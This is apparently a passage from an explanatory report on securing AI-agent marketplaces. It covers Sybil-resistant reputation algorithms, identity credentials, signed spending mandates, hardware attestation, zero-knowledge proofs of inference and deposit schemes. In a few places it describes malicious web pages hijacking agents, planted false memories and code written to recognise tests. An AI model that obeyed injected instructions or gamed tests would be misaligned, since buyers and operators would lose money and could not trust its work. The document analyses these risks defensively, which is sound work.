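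The best-known example uses maximum flow. Each link has a capacity, and a seller's score is the maximum total that could flow from the buyer to the seller along all routes. Suppose a buyer trusts agent P for $6 and agent Q for $4. P trusts an honest seller, H, for $5, and Q trusts H for $3. H's score is $8, with $5 arriving through P and $3 through Q.

Q also trusts M, the attacker's agent, for $1. M declares trust in a thousand fakes for $1 million each, and every fake declares the same trust in T, a seller that the attacker also owns. But all flow from the buyer to T must pass through the link from Q to M, which has a capacity of $1. T's score is therefore $1, and it would still be $1 with a million fakes.

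This rests on a general theorem that the maximum flow between two points equals the capacity of the smallest "cut", the set of links with the least total capacity whose removal would separate them. The attacker can add any number of links among its own identities, but it can enlarge the cut between honest agents and fakes only by gaining more trust from an honest agent.

*Anduin* (2026) applies the idea to a marketplace for AI agents and measures trust by money spent. Each route runs from the buyer to a provider the buyer has used, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a new provider that customer has used. The new provider's score cannot exceed the total the buyer has paid to providers it knows. This guarantee assumes that an attacker cannot alter the record of the buyer's payments.

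Fakes can still get onto these routes by spending real money. If the buyer has paid provider P $60, a fake customer can buy $30 of work from P and report an enormous purchase from the attacker's seller, which gives that seller a score of $30. The attacker has to pay an honest provider, but it gets $30 worth of work in return. The same purchase also gives its seller a score of $30 with each of P's other customers who has spent at least that much. The score alone therefore limits how far fakes can mislead any one buyer, but the attacker's total takings still grow with the number of buyers.

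### Value, rank and total

Loiseau calls a reputation function value-sybilproof if an attacker cannot use fake identities to get a higher score, and rank-sybilproof if the attacker cannot use them to overtake anyone in the ranking. Maximum flow is value-sybilproof but not rank-sybilproof.

Suppose a buyer trusts M for $3, M trusts a rival seller W for $3, and another route brings W an extra $1. W's score is $4 and M's is $3. If M withdraws its trust in W, W drops to $1 and M moves into first place with its own score unchanged. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, say that maximum flow also protects rank, but they assume that a separate mechanism makes agents report their dealings honestly, which would rule out this manipulation.

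PathRank, which scores a seller by the shortest chain of trust that leads to it, prevents agents from improving either their score or their rank through manipulation. An agent can lengthen or break only the chains that run through it, and any agent further along those chains already ranks below it. But a seller with one endorsement from a close contact ranks above a seller with fifty endorsements from slightly more distant agents. The formula ignores those fifty endorsements, which may contain much better information.

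Neither property limits an attacker's total gain. In the flow example, T is only one of the attacker's agents. Each of the thousand fakes also has a score of $1 when looked up separately, so a buyer that gives each of them a $1 job could lose $1,000. Stannat and colleagues therefore compare everything a group of fakes can gain with what the attacker contributed. They call an attack strongly beneficial if the attacker gains something without contributing anything, or if the ratio of gain to contribution grows without limit as the attacker adds fakes. Maximum flow is vulnerable to strongly beneficial attacks.

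The remedy is to reduce trust each time an agent cheats. When the first fake cheats, the buyer takes $1 off its link to Q, and Q takes $1 off its link to M. Q's link to M is now at zero, so the other 999 fakes have a score of zero. If Q refuses to cut off M, the buyer keeps reducing its trust in Q and can lose at most $4 that way. Whatever the other agents do, the buyer's total loss cannot exceed the $10 of trust it started with.

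*AgentValve* (2026) applies this kind of bound to payments rather than ratings. It is a protocol for deciding which payments to authorise in agent markets that anyone can join, and it bounds a payer's exposure by the capacity of the cut between honest and dishonest agents. Adding fake agents, or increasing the trust that existing fakes claim in one another, does not change that bound.

Scoring agents from the buyer's own viewpoint does not stop every fake identity from earning credit, as Sven Seuken and David Parkes showed in 2011. Suppose M has done some real work for a buyer, and K, an honest newcomer, has worked only for M. If indirect evidence counts at all, the buyer must give K some credit. But M can create a fake identity and report that it did the same work as K. The buyer can't distinguish the two except by name, so the fake gets the same credit.

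Stannat and colleagues dispute how bad this is, because M had to do real work first. They argue that the ratio of gain to contribution should be kept finite, so that an attacker that wants unlimited work from others must also contribute without limit. That standard is sensible, but it still allows an attacker to gain a hundred times what it contributes. The basic difficulty also remains, since a rule that helps honest newcomers will usually help some fake identities.

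### Trusted peers and social graphs

If every buyer has its own scores, a seller has no public reputation to show to strangers. EigenTrust, an algorithm of 2003 for file-sharing networks, produces one score per participant for everybody by starting from a few "pre-trusted" peers. Each participant divides one unit of trust among those it has dealt with. Imagine a walker who follows these links at random, choosing better-trusted participants more often, and who at each step has a probability a of jumping back to a pre-trusted peer. A participant's score is the share of time that the walker spends there. In symbols, the scores t satisfy

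t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap,

where C contains the divided trust and p is the walker's starting distribution over pre-trusted peers.

Fakes are not in p, so the walker can reach them only through an honest participant's link. Suppose that a is 0.1, that 1% of the walker's steps along honest participants' links lead to fakes, and that fakes link only to one another. The share S of its time that the walker spends on fakes then satisfies S = 0.9S + 0.9 × 0.01 × (1 − S), which gives S ≈ 0.08. Together the fakes have about 8% of the total score, however many of them there are.

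Capping scores does not necessarily limit how much an attacker can take. Stannat and colleagues discuss personalised PageRank, a closely related method in which the walker always returns to a single participant. Its scores cannot exceed 1, but an attacker can add one fake identity, link it heavily to its own in both directions, and take far more from the network than it puts in. The walker moves back and forth between the two identities, which keeps their scores high, and cheating does not use up those scores.

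EigenTrust also depends on the choice of pre-trusted peers. If everyone is pre-trusted, the algorithm becomes symmetric and the copying attack works again. Stannat and colleagues say that EigenTrust is not fully distributed because it relies on pre-trusted agents. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) tested a similar method by simulating Sybil attacks aimed at destroying one user's score. With as many fakes as original users, the target still kept about 40% of its reputation. Adding pre-trusted users made the method more robust, but this defence failed completely when the attacker was a pre-trusted user.

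In an agent market, a marketplace or a wallet company might choose the pre-trusted peers. Choosing carefully at the start may not be enough, because an operator can later swap an agent's model and an attacker can hijack even an honest agent.

SybilLimit (2008) uses a social network, in which links stand for real relationships, instead of naming trusted peers. Each participant takes many short random walks along the links, and accepts another participant if enough of their walks end at the same places. The method assumes that the honest part of the network is "fast-mixing", meaning that a short walk can end almost anywhere in it. If few links connect honest people to fakes, most honest walks never reach the fakes.

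Under these assumptions, the number of fakes accepted per attack link (a link between an honest participant and a fake) grows only with the logarithm of the network's size. With a million users, it is roughly 10 to 30. An attacker with five attack links could get roughly 50 to 150 fakes accepted, and creating millions more would not help.

Real social networks may not mix this fast. They contain close-knit groups with few outside contacts, which can look much like clusters of fake identities. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites work by Grant Schoenebeck and colleagues showing that attacks on the edges of a network defeat this family of methods.

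A more basic problem is that agents have no friendships to use as links. Past transactions are the obvious substitute, but they are cheap to create. If a 30-cent purchase counted as a link, an attacker could buy 100 links for $30 and, at SybilLimit's rate, get 1,000 to 3,000 fake identities accepted. Links between operators with long-standing contracts would be harder to fake, but they would leave out most newcomers.

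### Making raters earn their influence

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami's influence limiter, published in 2007, lets anyone rate but gives new raters almost no influence until their ratings have proved useful. Suppose the system predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how satisfied a buyer will be with a seller, and each rater starts with a reputation of 0.001. A new rater's first report moves the prediction only that fraction of the way towards the value it suggests. Once the buyer has judged the work, the rater gains reputation if its report improved the prediction and loses reputation if the report made it worse.

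A rater with little reputation can do little harm, and it loses reputation when it does any. Resnick and Sami prove that the net damage from a group of fake raters cannot exceed the group's total starting reputation. For a thousand fakes starting at 0.001 each, the limit is 1, equivalent to one completely wrong prediction. The fakes can behave well for months and then mislead the buyer, but the harm they do can exceed their earlier good by at most their starting reputation.

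Honest raters also start at 0.001, so the system wastes much of what they first report. If each of an honest rater's reports would improve the prediction by 0.1, its reputation grows by 10% with each report and reaches full influence after 73. A lower starting reputation protects against more fakes but lengthens this wait. The guarantee also needs some limit on the number of identities, because a million fakes at 0.001 each could do up to a thousand times as much damage.

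The limiter also depends on the buyer finding out how good the work was. If a buyer misses an invented court case in a supplier report and gives the report a good rating, the system will reward the raters who recommended the seller.

In 2009, Resnick and Sami studied chains of trust in which each party keeps an account for every other party it deals with. A buyer can hire a seller directly if the seller's balance covers the possible loss. If not, an intermediary can put its own balance at risk. Rewarding success is difficult because if a good job increased trust in both the seller and the intermediary, one operator could play both parts and earn the reward twice, or create a longer chain and earn it ten times.

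Resnick and Sami call a protocol sum-sybilproof if an operator cannot increase its total balance this way. They prove that under every such protocol, total trust can sometimes be expected to shrink even when the deals are profitable on average. They also present a protocol in which trust grows as fast as sum-sybilproofness allows. For trust to grow, markets may therefore have to limit the use of intermediaries, although strangers start trading through them.

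In *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, Christiano (2016) compares the patchwork of existing defences to cryptography before it had a formal theory of security. The paper presents a system and proves, under very pessimistic assumptions, that each honest user's worst-case loss grows more slowly than the number of interactions per user and does not depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with different tastes can share the system. As with the influence limiter, honest users still suffer some bad deals while the system learns which users are reliable.

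### Limiting the number of identities

Several of these bounds become more useful if something limits the number of fakes, and Douceur's theorem means that this usually requires trusting somebody.

| Limit | What it does | Whom others must trust | How an attacker can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration fee | Makes each identity cost money | Whoever sets and enforces the fee | Pay, when the gain is large enough |
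| Personhood credential | Gives each person one credential | The issuer that checks for duplicates | Rent or buy other people's credentials |
| Verified operator | Ties agents to a known person or company | The verifier and the records it uses | Set up shell companies |
| Deposit | Ties up money for each identity | Whoever decides when the operator forfeits it | Put up more money |

A fee is the simplest limit on fake accounts. At $1 per account, a thousand fake buyers cost $1,000, but as with entry fees for sellers, this deters only attackers who stand to gain less than they pay. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* relies on registration costs to prevent mass creation of identities. Its theorem on "Sybil resistance" addresses the narrower problem of one agent impersonating another that has already registered. Anyone buying a product described as Sybil-resistant should ask which of the two problems it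 prevents.

A personhood credential is a digital credential showing that its holder is a real person with only one such credential from that issuer, ideally without revealing who they are. It resembles Friedman and Resnick's once-in-a-lifetime identifiers, but can work across many services. An issuer might check for duplicates with biometrics or government documents. Another method is a "pseudonym party", where people meet in person and each leaves with one credential. If all the parties are held at the same time, they meet two of Douceur's conditions unusually well, because each person has exactly one body and can't be in two places at once.

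The hard part is making sure that nobody gets two credentials. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that trusted certification is the only approach with the potential to eliminate Sybil attacks completely, but that Douceur offered no way to ensure uniqueness. In practice, someone has to check applicants manually or in person, which is expensive, and must also find and revoke lost or stolen credentials. People may also sell their credentials. If ratings posted with a credential are worth $50 to a dishonest seller, some holders will let the seller use it for $20.

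*Toward Web 4.0* argues that proof of personhood does not transfer to AI agents, because they have no bodies and cost almost nothing to duplicate. It suggests basing uniqueness on operator attestations, deposits or model "fingerprints", and warns against relying on a single registrar. Fingerprints look like the weakest of the three. Two unrelated operators may use the same model, and one operator can use fifty different models, so the number of models is a poor measure of the number of independent parties.

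Personhood credentials seem more useful if they apply to operators, so that a rating system counts all of one person's agents as one rater. Companies would need a different check, such as a search of a business register. A buyer would still rely on the issuer to count people correctly. If the issuer secretly created a million extra credentials, the ratings alone might not reveal it.

### A guarantee about losses

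In theory, then, reputation can support a verifiable guarantee about how much an attacker can take, but that guarantee does not cover whether any particular agent will behave well. The buyer with $10 of trust can lose at most $10 to dishonest agents, provided that it never risks more than the flow allows and deducts every loss. This holds even if the adversary creates unlimited identities and reports anything it likes about them. It assumes that nobody can alter the buyer's own links and that the buyer notices when a job goes wrong.

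Anyone who can see the buyer's links can check the $10 limit by adding two numbers. Calculating the tighter limit of $1, for losses to M and its fakes, requires knowing which links lead to the attacker, and an outsider generally cannot know this. Which links lead to the attacker can also change. If P and Q run on the same model and one malicious web page hijacks both, all of the buyer's $10 is at risk. The $10 limit still holds in that case, so it is the better one to rely on.

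This protection has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. The buyer may have to turn down a sound $20 report from an honest seller because the seller's links support only $8. *Anduin* has a related problem, since it cannot rank providers that have all reached the buyer's limit. An outsider who wants to check the calculation also has to see who has paid whom, which many businesses would rather keep private.

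This rule disadvantages new buyers most. A buyer with no past dealings has no links, so every seller has a score of zero and the rule does not let the buyer hire anyone. Its maximum loss is therefore also zero. To get started, the buyer can risk small amounts on strangers or borrow a list of trusted agents from a bank or marketplace. Borrowing a list is faster, but the buyer then depends on whoever drew it up.

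## Cryptographic verification: what is proved and what is not

A new buyer has no past dealings to compute a score from, but it can ask a seller for evidence about the job itself. Cryptographic evidence varies in strength. A signature shows which key approved an action, secure hardware can report which code it loaded, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a particular model produced a particular text. Stronger evidence is harder to produce, and even the strongest does not show that a supplier report is sound.

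### Signatures and delegated authority

A valid digital signature, like the one on an agent card, shows that someone with access to the private key signed that exact message, but it does not identify the signer. Signing and checking each take well under a millisecond on an ordinary computer.

Two further tools connect keys to names and facts. A decentralised identifier is a lasting name that leads to a list of its owner's current public keys, so the owner can replace a key and keep the name. A credential adds a signed statement from somebody else, such as a bank's confirmation that it has checked the company behind a key. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Binding Agent ID* that the holder can use a zero-knowledge proof to reveal only part of a credential. For example, an operator could show that an approved institution has verified its identity without revealing its own name.

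Credentials can also pass on authority. Suppose that Maria, a purchasing manager, lets her buyer agent spend up to $50 on supplier research. The agent gives part of the work to a sub-agent, which orders the $20 report. The seller receives three signed documents:

| Document | Whose key signs it | Whom it authorises or addresses | Limit | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mandate | Maria's | The buyer agent's key | $50, supplier research only | Friday, 18:00 |
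| Second mandate | The buyer agent's | The sub-agent's key | $20, supplier research only | Thursday, 12:00 |
| Order | The sub-agent's | The seller | $20 for one report | – |

The seller checks the three signatures and that each mandate names the key that signed the next document. It then confirms that the second mandate is no broader than the first, that the order fits within both, and that neither mandate has expired or been revoked. If every check passes, the holder of Maria's key authorised this purchase through the buyer agent. This assumes that nobody has stolen any of the keys and that the seller has Maria's real public key, a correct clock and an up-to-date list of revoked mandates.

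These checks do not enforce the spending limit. Each seller sees only its own order, so the sub-agent could show the same mandate to ten sellers and spend $200. The buyer agent could also give $20 mandates to five different sub-agents. A limit on the total works only if every payment passes through an account that tracks the total spent. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses signed mandates to limit what an agent may spend, and how newer kinds of Ethereum account can give an agent limited, revocable authority instead of the account's private key.

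The World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), by the head of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards, calls for much the same things: a verifiable identity for every agent, a defined scope for every transaction, and authority that a real person can withdraw. It argues that merchants otherwise cannot tell a legitimate purchase from one by a compromised agent. But mandates only partly solve that problem, because a hijacked agent still has its key. If text on a malicious web page causes Maria's sub-agent to order a worthless $20 report before Thursday noon, every check passes. The mandate mainly helps by capping what she can lose this way at $20, provided her account enforces the limit.

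A thief who copies the agent's key can use it from another machine. Lin and colleagues point out that the thief can run entirely different code and still produce valid signatures on its output. A buyer that wants to know what software is using a key needs another kind of evidence.

### Attestation by secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Each chip uses a secret key to sign reports on what it has loaded, and the chip's maker has certified the matching public key.

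The report contains a measurement, which is a kind of fingerprint of the software. A hash function, H, turns a file of any size into a short value that changes if anyone alters even one character of the file. In a typical design, each stage of the software is hashed before it starts, and the chip adds the result to a running value:

new measurement = H(old measurement, hash of the next stage).

The final measurement therefore depends on every stage and on their order. To use it, a buyer sends the seller a fresh random number, and the chip returns a signed report containing that number and the measurement. The random number prevents the seller from reusing an old report. The buyer checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with the value it expects. The report usually also contains a key for an encrypted connection, so the buyer knows it is talking to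 the program in the report.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded software with this measurement. The buyer has to trust the chip's maker, and someone must have read the source code and confirmed that it produces the same measurement. The measurement describes the software only at the moment it loads, so it stays the same if an attacker later exploits a bug in the program or hidden instructions in a web page hijack the agent.

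Attestation adds fairly little computing overhead because the chip runs the model in the ordinary way. *VET Your Agent* (2025), which compares ways of verifying what an agent did, notes that current secure hardware can run state-of-the-art language models.

The main weakness of hardware attestation is physical tampering. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published several attacks on the chips used for it, including Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. They placed a small circuit board between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost about $50 to $1,000. The chips encrypt their memory, but the same content at the same address always gave the same encrypted result, which let the researchers infer secrets or substitute old data. In some attacks, they recovered keys used to sign attestation reports. With such a key, a seller could run any software and sign a report that named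 the approved software instead.

The chip makers replied that their products are not designed to resist attacks by someone with physical access to the machine. This is reasonable if the customer rents a server from a large cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders. But in an agent market, the buyer is worried about the seller, who may own the machine. The buyer can insist that the agent run in a well-known data centre, but must then trust the data centre's physical security and staff as well as the chip.

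### Proving what a model computed

A proof of inference does not depend on a special chip. The provider wants to show that

y = F(W, x, r),

where W is the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), x is the prompt, r is the seed for any random choices, and y is the reply. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, defines the security goal precisely. No provider with realistic computing power should have more than a negligible chance of getting a false reply accepted.

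The provider first commits to the model's weights. It hashes them in blocks, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single short value remains. It publishes this value, so any later change to the weights would be detectable. The provider then runs the model on a prompt and builds a proof that the committed weights produce the reply from that prompt.

Checking the proof can be much quicker than repeating the full calculation because random tests catch errors with little computation. Most of a language model's work is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose a provider claims that C = AB, where each matrix has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns. The buyer can pick a random column of numbers, v, and compare Cv with A(Bv). This takes about 75 million multiplications, while computing AB in the usual way takes 125 billion. With arithmetic modulo a prime p,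 a wrong C passes the test with probability at most 1/p.

This simple test requires the buyer to have all three matrices. Many proof systems avoid this with the sumcheck protocol, which takes a series of rounds to reduce a claim about a huge sum to a claim about one random point. The provider then uses its commitment to prove that last claim. A false claim passes with probability at most nd/|F|, where n is the number of rounds, d is the degree of the polynomials the provider sends, and |F| is the number of possible random challenges. With 40 rounds, a degree of 10 and 2¹²⁴ possible challenges, this is less than 2⁻¹¹⁵. In practice the provider derives the challenges by hashing everything it has sent so far, so anyone can check the proof later without contacting the provider.

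A language model passes its data through a stack of similar layers, and Wang uses a separate proof for each one. Each proof includes fingerprints of the data entering and leaving the layer. The buyer checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output fingerprint matches the next layer's input fingerprint. The chance of error adds up across layers, but is only about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.

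*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system for much larger models and explains two difficulties for providers. One is rounding. Ordinary AI hardware can give slightly different results depending on the order in which it adds numbers, and a single changed word can change everything after it. Sable therefore replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and specifies how every result is rounded. The provider must serve this version, which is somewhat less accurate. In tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, the whole-number version picked the same next token (word or piece of a word) as the original 86.3% of the time. It scored 81.8% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 83.2% for the original.

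The other difficulty is arithmetic modulo p, in which 5 and p + 5 count as the same number, so a provider could pass off a false calculation as a true one. Sable's p is about 2.1 billion, and Solberg has to prove for every step that the true values stay small enough to rule this out. The same problem affects lookups, in which the provider proves that each value of a complicated function comes from a fixed table. If a provider used the same false entry p times, the errors would cancel out. Since a 16,384-token proof involves about 720 billion lookups, Sable splits them into 726 batches, each with fewer than p lookups.

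The guarantee is unusually complete because it covers every word of the reply, the random choices, and the rule for when to stop, so a provider cannot cut an answer short. The buyer supplies a random number that helps determine the seed. The buyer must also get the commitment from a source other than the provider. If the model is open, anyone can recompute the commitment from the published weights.

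The buyer also has to see the whole prompt, including any instructions the provider added. This is awkward for an agent that writes supplier reports, because its instructions may be its main trade secret. Each Sable proof also reveals a little about the model's weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct them all, so the system suits only open models. Other systems hide the weights, but a commitment to secret weights shows only that the provider used the model it committed to. The buyer still needs some other reason to think that model is good.

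Proof systems can also contain mistakes. Solberg tested Sable with deliberate forgeries and found that one would have succeeded if a certain limit had been 15 instead of 14. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a proof system whose security rested on about 30 pages of difficult mathematics. Nobody outside the company had reviewed the argument, so the company tried having a computer check it. Buyers may not be able to see the security argument at all. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that one company's launch post claimed 100 bits of security without naming its proof system or publishing a security analysis, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

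### What the proofs cost

The size of the models whose inferences providers can prove has grown quickly. In 2025, *zkGPT* proved an inference by GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds, while the more general *ZKTorch* (2025) took about ten minutes. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) proved a tiny model on a laptop. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The largest example here is FlashProve, an Anthropic system that Solberg compares with Sable.

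| System | Model and parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jolt Atlas* | nanoGPT, 0.25 million | 14 s | 0.5 s |
| *zkGPT* | GPT-2, about 120 million | Under 25 s | – |
| *ZKTorch* | GPT-2, about 120 million | 599 s | 12 s |
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion | 388 s | 2.4 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | 223 s for 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | – |

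The times come from different machines and different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Unlike Sable, FlashProve hides the weights, but by default each of its proofs covers only the next token after the prompt. It can check every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Llama 4 Maverick also uses only about 16 billion of its parameters per token.

In December 2025, *VET Your Agent* called proofs of large-scale inference prohibitively expensive. That is now too pessimistic for some uses, though proving still takes far longer than running the model. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove work that its own server does in 1.86 seconds. That is about 50 times as long as its own server takes, and about 90 times as long as a faster, conventional server takes. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) reports 40.9 seconds to prove one block of a model that takes 0.09 seconds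 to run, or about 450 times as long. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* reasonably describes industry systems as early-stage infrastructure that cannot yet replace ordinary serving.

The cost of proofs for the $20 report depends on how often the agent calls its model. Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so proofs for 62 calls of that length would add $3.97 and take almost all of the seller's $4 profit. Generating them would take one graphics processor about 96 minutes. The buyer would have to download more than 8 gigabytes of proofs and spend about 20 minutes checking them on one processor core. Proofs make more sense for a $20,000 acquisition study, or for the few calls that matter most.

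Checking a proof can take longer than running the model again. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, checking took 0.18 seconds, twice as long as the original calculation. A buyer with the weights and suitable hardware may therefore prefer to rerun the job. A proof is more useful when the buyer lacks the weights or the hardware, or when many people need to check the same result.

Partial proofs take less computation than full ones. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a system in which the provider commits to all of the model's intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along one path through the network. The buyer checks them in about 12 milliseconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of layers and includes a test on a 70-billion-parameter model, though only a single run.

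Checking a random sample of layers is a good way to catch a provider that replaces the whole model, because almost every layer will then be wrong, but it is much worse at catching a small change. If a provider alters one of 80 layers and the buyer checks eight at random, the buyer misses the change 90% of the time.

### Tying an identity to a configuration

These tools could help prevent an operator from undermining reputation by replacing an agent's model or instructions and keeping the old ratings. Lin and colleagues try to do this by making the configuration part of the agent's identity. They compute an identifier from the agent's name, its user's identifier, a hash of its program and a hash of its profile (its security settings and the limits on what it may do). The user registers this identifier on a blockchain.

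When the agent meets a stranger, it proves that its current profile matches the registered hash, without revealing the profile. It runs this check inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which can produce a proof for an ordinary program. On a computer with an Apple M1 chip, the proof took 31 seconds to generate and 28 milliseconds to check. The agent then proves each turn of its work, and each new proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder a step. Proving a login and three turns took about 163 seconds, while the programs themselves ran in less than a tenth of a second.

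This proof does not cover the language model, because the agent, like many others, sends its prompts to a model on another company's server. The agent can prove that a reply came over an encrypted connection from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which model OpenAI used. If the provider updates the model, the agent's identifier stays the same even though the quality of its reports may change a great deal. *VET Your Agent* proposes a similar identity document and concludes that none of cryptographic proofs, secure hardware or repeating the computation is enough for today's agents that rent a model this way. The model provider would have to supply its own evidence.

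Even with such evidence, someone has to decide which changes matter. A configuration's hash changes completely whether someone corrects a spelling mistake in the instructions or replaces the model with one that invents court cases. If the hash also covers the agent's memory, it may change after every job.

If every change created a new identity, a seller with 500 good ratings would lose them by fixing a security bug, so it might delay the repair. Leaving memory out of the hash would keep the identity stable, but an attacker could then change the agent's behaviour unnoticed by planting false memories. Tools that run on someone else's server cause a similar problem, because the service can change while the tool's description stays the same.

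A better approach may be to record changes and let buyers judge them. Lin and colleagues' registry lets an owner update an agent and records the time and version of each update. The program and the profile have separate hashes, so a buyer can see which of the two changed. If 460 of a seller's 500 ratings predate a new model, a cautious buyer could count the latest 40 in full and give the others less weight. The buyer could also try both versions on sample jobs, though versions that behave alike on those may still differ on the next job.

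The history would also make an operator's reputation more informative. Buyers could see that an operator replaced its model shortly before complaints began, and hold this against its other agents. They would still need a way to identify the operator behind those agents, which a configuration hash does not provide.

### A correct run can still produce junk

Suppose the seller of the supplier report has valid signatures, an unchanged configuration and a proof that the promised model wrote every word. The report can still be worthless. The seller may have told the model to write something plausible without looking anything up, or given it accounts that are five years out of date. Or the model may have invented a lawsuit on its own. The proof is valid in all of these cases, because the model did produce that text from that prompt.

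*AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer on Schneier on Security, distinguishes the integrity of a system's inputs from that of its processing. One of its examples of an input failure is the Boeing 737 MAX crash in which faulty sensor data caused a flight-control system to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. A proof that the control program had run exactly as written would not have prevented the crash. The essay also classifies prompt injection as an input failure.

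Cryptography can establish where some inputs came from. A signed set of accounts, or a proof that a page came from a court's website, would show that a seller had not made the document up. But the accounts may still contain false figures, and a genuine page can contain hidden instructions. Lin and colleagues' face check has a similar gap. Before an agent starts work, the check proves that a new image of its user's face is close enough to the stored one. It doesn't prove that the new image came from the camera, so an operator who controls the device could submit the stored data as if it were new.

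The program may also be wrong. In 1996, the Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself after its software tried to fit a 64-bit number into 16 bits. Schneier and Ottenheimer call this a processing failure because the system did not transform its inputs correctly. The computer had still followed its code, so a proof of execution would have confirmed that the program ran as written. It would not have checked whether the program did what its designers wanted.

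The difference between following the program and doing the job well is especially large for a language model. Nobody has fully specified how the model should respond to every prompt, and its weights may contain harmful tendencies that its developer has not noticed. Wang states that the system's guarantee does not cover poisoned training data or inputs designed to mislead the model. Zhu and colleagues similarly conclude that blockchains can preserve a shared record of what agents did but cannot determine whether their reasoning was correct or a tool was safe to use.

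Proof of execution is still useful to a buyer who already has grounds to trust the model. If independent tests show that a certain model and set of instructions produce good supplier reports, the proof shows that the seller used them for this job and did not substitute something cheaper. The buyer can then treat the test results as evidence of this report's quality.

### Work that a buyer can check outright

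For some jobs the buyer can check the result itself and ignore how the seller produced it. Computer-checked mathematics is the clearest case. In a proof language such as Lean, a program accepts a proof only if each step follows from the rules. If the seller's proof of the buyer's theorem passes, the buyer needs to know nothing about the seller, its model or its past. The buyer has to trust only the checking program and its own statement of the theorem.

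That statement can be hard to get right, and a perfect proof of a slightly different theorem may be useless. According to Succinct, even experts often need ten times as long to write a proof in this form as they would by hand, which is why Succinct tried using an AI model for the work. FlashProve's developers proved in Lean that its protocol is secure, but they only tested the programs that carry it out, so a bug in those programs could still let a false proof through.

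Code with tests is easier to buy but comes with a weaker guarantee. A buyer can run a sorting program on a million lists and reject it if it sorts any of them wrongly. The program might still fail on the next list, or a dishonest seller might write it to recognise the tests and return the expected answers. Keeping some tests secret makes this harder. A buyer also learns little about side effects from testing the output, so a program that sorts correctly might still copy the buyer's customer records to another server.

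Many jobs can only be partly checked. *Lean4Agent* (2026) uses Lean to model an agent's planned steps and check whether each step did what it should. Lean can settle some conditions directly. For others, such as whether a web link works, the system calls an ordinary program outside Lean. When a condition is described only in words, the system uses a language model to judge it, and that model can make mistakes.

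The supplier report divides in much the same way. Software can confirm that the figures in a balance sheet add up. It can also check each cited lawsuit with one search of a court's register, which would catch an invented case if the register is online and complete. The competence of the supplier's managers is a matter of judgement, and a second model asked to assess it may share the first one's errors. Omissions are even harder to detect, because the buyer has to do the research again to find out whether the seller left out a lawsuit.

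## Deposits, random checks and recomputable records

Redoing the research behind every $20 report would cost a buyer about as much as the report. It is cheaper to check a few jobs at random and have the seller put down a deposit large enough that even a small chance of detection deters cheating. Such checks can also make reputations more reliable, because a record of checked jobs is harder to fake than ratings from unknown buyers.

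### The deposit that deters a cheat

Suppose the seller puts down S dollars before each job, and a checker examines a random share p of jobs after delivery. If the checker finds cheating, the seller loses the deposit and the $20 payment. A cheat therefore makes 20(1 − p) − pS on average, while an honest seller makes $4. Honesty pays if

S ≥ (20(1 − p) − 4)/p.

Equivalently, p(S + 20) ≥ 16, which means the expected penalty must be at least the $16 the seller saves by not doing the work.

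| Jobs checked | Deposit needed | Cost of checking, per job | Honest seller's average loss to wrongful findings, per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $60 | $3.20 | $0.12 |
| 5% | $300 | $0.80 | $0.15 |
| 1% | $1,580 | $0.16 | $0.16 |

The table assumes that a check costs $16 and that 1% of checks on honest work wrongly find cheating. The last column counts only lost deposits.

Rarer checks save money but tie up more capital and make each wrongful finding more expensive for the seller. With 5% of jobs checked, an honest seller suffers a wrongful finding about once in 2,000 jobs. It can easily afford the average cost of $0.15 a job, but each finding takes $300 at once, which is the profit from 75 jobs. With 1% checked, a wrongful finding costs the profit from 395 jobs, which could bankrupt a small operator.

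Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, derive a similar condition that allows for checks that miss cheating or wrongly penalise honest providers. The forfeited amount must exceed the saving from cheating divided by the difference between a cheating provider's chance of losing its deposit on a job and an honest provider's chance. If the checks are so poor that the two chances are equal, no deposit is large enough.

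A good reputation can replace part of the deposit. If the seller would also lose its $76 in future profits when caught, a $224 deposit is enough at a 5% checking rate.

### Where the formula fails

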